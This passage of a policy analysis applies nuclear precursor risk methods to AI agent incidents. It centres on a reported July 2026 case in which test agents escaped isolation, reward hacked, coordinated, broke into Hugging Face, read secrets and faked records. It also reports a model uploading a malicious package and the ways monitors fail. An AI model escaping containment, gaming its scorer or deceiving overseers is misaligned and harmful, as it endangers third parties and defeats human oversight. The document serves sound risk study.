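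For past incidents, analysts can turn to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. No agent in the catalog effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, but an agent that did erase its logs would be less likely to be included. METR also chose the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests, so analysts can't use the catalog to calculate how often such incidents occur.

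### Models of AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt PRA by replacing the list of components with a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can reach. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to harm, then place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, with written reasons. The numbers are the assessors' judgments, informed by whatever tests exist. The bands can be as wide as a factor of ten, so two assessors could disagree by a factor of five and still choose the same band. That is precise enough for deciding which risks to work on first, but for a $1 trillion catastrophe, an award based on a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 billion.

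The nonprofit SaferAI has gone further in quantifying risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The researchers took the figures for attacks without AI from threat reports and case studies, then asked experts how those figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems.

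Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so much work that it was done for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts.

The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. Experts far from the group's average ought to report a wide range of uncertainty, but some hardly did. The correlation between distance from the average and reported uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of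 ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Cybersecurity is the easier case. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that have not happened. Experts on loss of control have a similar problem. In the survey for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), participants ranked five scenarios differently because they disagreed about how persuasive an AI system would be. One participant thought persuasion would raise the chance of a dangerous decision by less than 5 percent because AI monitors would catch the problem. That estimate depends on how often the monitors fail, which nobody knows.

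The model closest to a precursor calculation appeared after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) describe a chain of five steps: an agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, escapes its environment, gains usable access to another system, keeps that access and avoids detection. They simulated the chain 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls.

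| Controls | Runs that ended in an outside incident |
|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 2.5% |
| Strong network isolation only | 1.9% |
| Strong monitoring only | 1.1% |
| Strong throughout | 0.3% |

The order of the best and worst rows stayed the same when Ozer and colleagues varied every coefficient by up to 25 percent. They say every input is an assumption, so the percentages are not based on data. They compare the top figure, 2.5 percent, with an experiment in which models tampered with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent, and find the two not obviously incompatible. But the top figure is 18 times as high, and the experiment measured something else.

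Two other approaches avoid probabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several measurements of a model's behavior into a score for how close it is to loss of control. The score had a correlation of 0.57 with failures in simulations, so it might help to rank models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) replaces fault and event trees with methods for finding unsafe control decisions and gradual drift in everyday practice. These methods can find dangers that a tree would miss, but they don't produce a number that a jury could use in a calculation.

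None of these models has passed the kind of test that events in the 1970s provided for the NRC's scores. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes have not happened and that near-misses, which could stand in for them, are poorly documented.

### Running an incident again

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent got past two safeguards before a third stopped it. The analyst restores the agent's conversation, files and tools to their state just after the second safeguard failed, then lets the agent continue in a sealed copy of its surroundings. The analyst repeats this many times and counts how often the agent gets past the third safeguard. If it succeeds in 20 of 1,000 runs, its estimated chance of success is 2 percent, with a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 3 percent.

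This follows the NRC's rule of taking the failures as given and treating the successes as matters of chance, but it uses a count of failures instead of an assumed failure rate. The result depends on the restart point, just as the chemical tank's risk depended on how many safeguards had already failed.

Nobody seems to have published a count of this kind for a real near-miss, but researchers have built most of the tools. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI reviewer identifies the step where a failed agent went wrong and proposes a different action. The testers reset the environment to its exact state before that step, carry out the new action and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times and count how often the agent completes the task. A precursor analyst would instead keep the agent's original action and count how often the run ended in disaster.

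Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has re-run part of a real incident. Claude Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was false and ran the model again. Such edits need care, because *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text into a model's reasoning by hand had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with generating many continuations and choosing one with the desired property.

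The largest test of re-running so far covers ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies and later compared the rates with those seen after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

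The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the real product. The researchers calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test setup had copied the product perfectly.

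An agent's surroundings are much harder to copy than a chat. The agent may have made hundreds of changes to files and websites, and letting it act on the real ones again could cause the harm the analyst is trying to measure. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time. After the second model received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give.

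A simulation can look realistic and still give the wrong rate. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reviews earlier work on replaying agents and finds that none of it includes the required measure of how faithfully the replays reproduce the original. An expert witness would need that figure. The simplest check is to re-run the incident unchanged and see how often the agent repeats what it did.

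### Behavior too rare to count

Re-running works well for probabilities like 2 percent, but an agent might cause a catastrophe only once in a million runs. If the probability is p, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95 percent upper limit after n runs with no catastrophe. After 3,000 such runs, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, that result would be consistent with any award up to about $1 billion.

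Lowering the limit to 1 in 1 million, the NRC's threshold for a precursor, takes 3 million runs without a bad outcome. Seeing one bad outcome doesn't establish its probability either. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of models that repeat their training text, explains that enough samples to find a rare output once may still be too few to estimate how often it occurs.

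A near-miss makes the probability of a disaster easier to measure. Suppose a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The probability of disaster from the start is 1 in 1 million. If two safeguards have already failed, an analyst who reruns the system from that point has to measure only the 1 in 100 chance that the third fails, and 1,000 runs should produce about 10 failures.

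Researchers have also found ways to estimate rare behavior from fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, each one counts as a thousandth of an answer. So if 50 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate for the original model is:

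50/500 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

In practice the correction differs for each answer. The estimates generally matched those from 10 to 20 times as many ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a plaintiff would have to get from the developer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered. They stop its answers partway, shift more of the runs to the answers that seem to be heading for the rare event, and adjust the count to account for the shift.

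Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast what a model will do across far more requests than anyone has tested. They first measure how likely each test request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. They then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous requests. If p is the probability for the most dangerous of n requests, they assume:

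−log p = C × n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose the worst request in 100 gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10⁶, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1 time in 10⁵. The exponent falls by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Under the formula, it falls by a sixth of its current value with every further tenfold increase in requests, to 4.17 for 10,000 and 3.47 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore get a harmful answer about 1 time in 3,000.

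Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used the results of 1,000 or fewer requests to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. They also forecast power-seeking choices, but only on multiple-choice questions.

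Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, rose from about 1 in 1 million to 19 percent with the most effective rewording.

An analyst who re-runs an incident from its exact wording may therefore get a precise estimate that covers too narrow a set of cases. The NRC's analysts also had to choose whether to vary the details of the Davis-Besse incident, and letting the size of the cavity vary raised the estimated chance of a leak a thousandfold. Someone analyzing an AI incident should vary the details too, and would have to justify how far.

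### Objections and replies

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. In re-runs of real conversations, the rates of this label and two other signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Starting from a real incident should help in the same way, provided the simulated tools don't reveal the test. If they do, the model could recognize all 3,000 clean runs as tests, and the 3/n limit would mean little for real use.

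Developers also replace their models every few months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so no earlier model could have supplied its rate. Sometimes the old rates do hold up, and for GPT-5.4 the previous model's rates predicted the new ones about as well overall as the simulated conversations did. Replacement is less of a problem for a damages award, because the relevant model is the one that caused the incident, and a court could order the developer to keep it.

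Human attackers are a harder problem. Someone who finds a request that works 1 time in 1,000 can send it 1,000 times, for a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Attackers also change their methods when something fails, and Jones and colleagues say their forecasts don't allow for this. In a near-miss, the attacker has already turned up, so the analyst no longer needs to estimate the number of attackers or attempts. Those were among the estimates that SaferAI's experts disagreed about most. The analyst could also hire skilled attackers to continue from the recorded state, although a different team might do better or worse.

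An analysis can also miss routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues report the workshop's view that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. PRA has the same weakness, as Fukushima showed. Re-running has an advantage over an event tree because the agent chooses its own path and may find one that the analyst left out, but it can only find paths that exist in the simulated environment. A plaintiff might accept a lower bound, which would still support an award, but the developer would then pay for less risk than it had created.

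### When copies fail together

A developer may use the same model to do the work and to monitor it, and may run thousands of copies at once. Whatever misleads one copy may mislead the rest. Copies can also share what they learn. METR (2026) reports that agents in the July 2026 break-in posted more than 70,000 messages and files to their main message board.

Suppose three safeguards each fail 1 time in 10. If they are independent, all three fail 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that when the first one fails, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the same cause disables the other two. Otherwise they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is then:

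0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1 × 0.109 ≈ 0.011

This is about 11 times as high. The link also changes the score of a near-miss.

| Chance of disaster | Independent safeguards | Linked safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything fails | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| After the first fails | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| After the first two fail | 0.1 | 0.57 |

The last row rises so much because the second failure is evidence of a shared cause. Under Weil's proposal, a defendant could owe nearly six times as much because of a shared cause that may be very hard to prove.

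Most current AI risk models ignore such links. Jackson and colleagues say these models assume independence, which is "rarely justified" because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modeling every link is hard because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Ozer and colleagues account for part of this dependence by having the agent's capability influence four of the five steps in their model.

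The NRC estimates the links between a plant's safeguards from decades of equipment failures. AI analysts could measure some of the links between an AI system's safeguards by testing them together, with the same models that the developer used. They could also show the monitor only runs where the agent had already got past the first safeguard. If the monitor misses 10 percent of all bad behavior but 50 percent of it in these runs, the safeguards' failures are linked.

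### What the state reporting laws would add

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's takes effect at the same time, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

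Over time, the reports could give state officials a more regular record of serious incidents than METR could assemble from public documents. Officials could use it to see which initiating events recur and whether the same safeguards keep failing. The Illinois audits might also reveal how developers test their safeguards.

But analysts need reports of near-misses as well as serious incidents, and a duty to report only "critical" incidents may leave out many near-misses. Nuclear plant owners have to report certain events even if every backup works. A comparable rule for AI would cover every case in which an agent left its permitted environment, even if it did no harm.

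Incident reports alone also can't provide a failure rate. Ten reports of a monitor missing an attack could mean it fails constantly or almost never, depending on how many attacks it caught. To calculate the rate, analysts would need developers to count the attacks the monitor caught as well. To re-run an incident, they would need the model, the logs and a copy of the agent's environment. A developer could delete all of these after filing its report unless a law or court order required it to keep them.

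## What happens when the method is tried on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face?

An analyst can apply most of the NRC's steps to the Hugging Face break-in, but the result depends on which disaster the analyst chooses as the end point and on failure rates that nobody has published. With invented rates, the estimated chance that the incident would have led to mass harm can range from 1 in a million to 1 in 37.

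### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

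OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13. The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed. According to Agentpedia's summary of its disclosure, Hugging Face saw no tampering with the public material on its platform. The company locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20.

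OpenAI's report also discloses other incidents from 2026. In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages and reached the internet without permission. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal service, which went down on July 4 under their heavy use. On July 19, agents running on a different experimental model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain that access. That day, agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's systems.

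### The initiating event

The agents reached the internet on July 8, which is the closest match to a reactor's initiating event. Starting the analysis from July 11, when they were inside Hugging Face, would not change the score, because the method takes every failure in the incident as given.

The weaknesses had also existed for about eight weeks, from the first internet access on May 26 to July 20, except for a short break in early July while OpenAI made repairs. To calculate a ΔCDP for those weeks, the analyst would need to estimate how often agents with such access start an attack, and eight weeks of one company's tests is very little evidence for that estimate.

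### Which safeguards failed?

The table applies the NRC's rule for failures and successes to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What happened | Chance of failure in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the agents | Failed | 1 |
| Training the agents to stay within their task | Failed | 1 |
| OpenAI's monitoring during the attack | Failed | 1 |
| Safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products | Switched off | 1 |
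| Hugging Face's outer defenses | Failed | 1 |
| Hugging Face's detection and lockout | Held on July 13 | Its ordinary chance |
| OpenAI's shutdown of the tests | Held from July 19 | Its ordinary chance |
| Protection against agents copying the model itself | Apparently never tested | Its ordinary chance |
| Defenses of more dangerous targets, such as hospitals | Never tested | Their ordinary chance |

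OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It has since found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems it should leave alone. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Neither finding would lower the score, because under the NRC's rules, equipment that is out of service and improvements made after an incident don't count.

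The failure of the agents' training is one of the few failures with a measured rate. METR found that of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in. But the agents were encouraging each other, so they don't count as 533 independent tests.

Two other events are hard to classify. The first came early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI's first alert after the attack came a week later, so the stop was probably not a deliberate response. If it was an accident, the analyst should treat it as luck, like the lunch break at Millstone, and include the chance that the coordinators would have kept going.

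An agent also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code. The change never reached the live service, but OpenAI does not report who or what stopped it. A safeguard held if a reviewer rejected the change, but it was not tested if the agent withdrew the change first.

### Which disaster?

For reactors, the NRC chose core damage as the end state long before any particular incident. An analyst of the Hugging Face break-in would have to choose an end state afterwards, from at least three candidates.

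The agents had already stolen some data, so little else had to go wrong for the theft to become wider. If Hugging Face had been slower to lock them out, they could have taken more.

Lasting loss of control was further away. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. To keep running after that, they would have had to copy the model to computers elsewhere, and people would have had to fail to find and shut down the copies in time. The events of July 19 may have been closer to this end state than the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems that day. OpenAI treats the two as separate chains of events, so an analyst should score them separately.

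To cause mass harm, the agents would have had to attack something that many lives depend on, defeat its defenses, and continue, with nobody stopping them, until the damage was done.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that one more safeguard failing would have led to wider data theft, two to lasting loss of control, and three to mass harm, and that each safeguard had a 0.01 to 0.3 chance of failing. Both the numbers of safeguards and the range are invented for illustration.

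| End state | Safeguards left | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider data theft | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Lasting loss of control | 2 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 900 |
| Mass harm | 3 | 0.000001 | 0.027 | 27,000 |

The lowest estimate of the probability of mass harm is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. The highest is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1 in 37. If the catastrophe would have cost $1 trillion, an award equal to the probability times that cost would be between $1 million and $27 billion.

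The uncertainty is greatest for mass harm, the end state that would add the most to punitive damages under Weil's proposal. Those damages are for uninsurable harm, and a company could probably insure itself against wider data theft, so that end state would add little or nothing.

For Davis-Besse, the NRC's results ranged from 0.002 to 0.03, a factor of 15. Comparing that directly with the factor of 27,000 overstates how much wider the AI estimate's range is, because the NRC changed one assumption at a time and the table changes all three together. If two safeguards stay at a middle value of about 0.055 and only the third varies, the probability of mass harm ranges from 0.00003 to 0.0009, a factor of 30.

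That is only twice the reactor's spread, but it understates the difference in uncertainty. The NRC had a model of the plant, test results for the pumps and a simulation of the cavity, whereas the range of 0.01 to 0.3 isn't based on any data. A simulation that varied the probabilities for all three safeguards independently, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale, would put 90 percent of its results between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 360. It would look more rigorous than the table, but its inputs would also be invented.

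The real figure could also lie outside the range. OpenAI had at least five opportunities to stop its agents between May and July:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the tests and advised that there was no need to stop them.
- On July 5 staff found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the affected service offline and made repairs, but the tests resumed on July 7.
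- From July 8 to 13 OpenAI did not detect the attack.
- On July 19 another alert led staff to stop the tests.

OpenAI failed to stop the problem for good on four of these five occasions, a failure rate of 0.8. If the chance that nobody would stop the agents in time were 0.8 instead of 0.3, the highest figure for mass harm would rise from 1 in 37 to about 1 in 14. Five occasions picked out in hindsight are far too few for a reliable rate, and staff would probably respond faster to an attack on a hospital. But the record gives no reason to treat 0.3 as the maximum. A shared cause that disabled several safeguards at once would raise the probability of mass harm further.

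### What were the agents trying to do?

The agents' apparent motive was to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the scoring program, which was the main motive for about 60. METR did not check the classifications in detail.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were looking for another way to pass. They had worked out the answers, but expected a program to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed without attacking anybody.

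One reading is that this motive made worse outcomes unlikely. Killing people or destroying data would not have improved a score. Activity against Hugging Face fell partly because the agents found nothing useful there, and one major coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing it after its searches turned up nothing. When agents tried to falsify records, the reasoning METR saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

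The other reading is that the safeguards failed against agents with no hostile aim. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back because of it. They chose Hugging Face because they thought it might have useful information, and they might have attacked a more dangerous target for the same reason. Their aims also went beyond the scoring program, since 66 of the 100 were interested in getting credentials or shared computing resources. The trigger was impossible tasks, which other tests and real jobs will also include. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

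Both readings can be right because they apply to different parts of the calculation. The motive lowers the chance that these agents would have chosen a target where many people could die, but not the chance that the target's defenses would have failed or that nobody would have stopped the agents in time. In the invented example, lowering the probability of choosing such a target from 0.3 to 0.01 makes mass harm 30 times less likely if the other two probabilities stay the same.

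How far to move it is an empirical question, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The most direct test would be to re-run the agents from partway through the attack, with a more dangerous target within reach.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations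 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged public nuisance, to restrict the company's future conduct and to impose civil penalties. The complaint's title does not mention compensation or punitive damages, so the case is not a test of Weil's proposal. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff for such a test, because it suffered the smaller harm that damages could compensate.

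In its opening paragraphs, the state argues that the attack was predictable but does not estimate the probability of a worse outcome. No published analysis appears to estimate this either. OpenAI's report gives no such figure, and Ozer and colleagues' simulation does not reconstruct this incident.

Proving that the attack was foreseeable would help to show that OpenAI should have known its agents might break into another company. Weil's formula would also need the chance, judged before the event, that such a break-in would become a catastrophe, and proof of foreseeability would not supply that missing number.

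Past incidents can't narrow the range much either. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents," according to Wells. Even if all 80 were similar and independent, the absence of a catastrophe would give a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/80, or 1 in 27, on the chance of catastrophe per incident, which is higher than the top of the invented range.

### The records an expert would need

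Most of the evidence for a better estimate belongs to OpenAI.

| Record | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' transcripts and messages | What they tried and why | OpenAI; METR studied about 1,300 transcripts |
| The experimental model | How often it would go further in a re-run | OpenAI |
| The test environment and its settings | What a re-run would have to reproduce | OpenAI |
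| Alerts since May, and what staff did about them | How often monitoring fails, and what OpenAI should have known | OpenAI |
| System logs from July 12 | Why so many agents stopped at once | Probably OpenAI |
| Server and access logs | What else the agents could have reached, and how the lockout worked | Hugging Face |
| Logs from other services the agents used | Whether anything was left running elsewhere | The companies that run or rent those services |

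State officials have been trying to get more information. California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A group of 15 states has also demanded transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

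The work would be hard even with full access. For METR's report, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to read most of them, and those agents made mistakes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the original agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An opposing lawyer would ask about the six-day visit, OpenAI's credits, the reading agents' mistakes and the faked entries.

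The biggest gap is that METR could not run the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI has since tested how often models break into systems during this kind of evaluation, but its report gives only the improvement from adding product safeguards, not the underlying rates. To replace the invented range of 0.01 to 0.3 with measurements, an expert would need those rates and probably a court order to run the model again.
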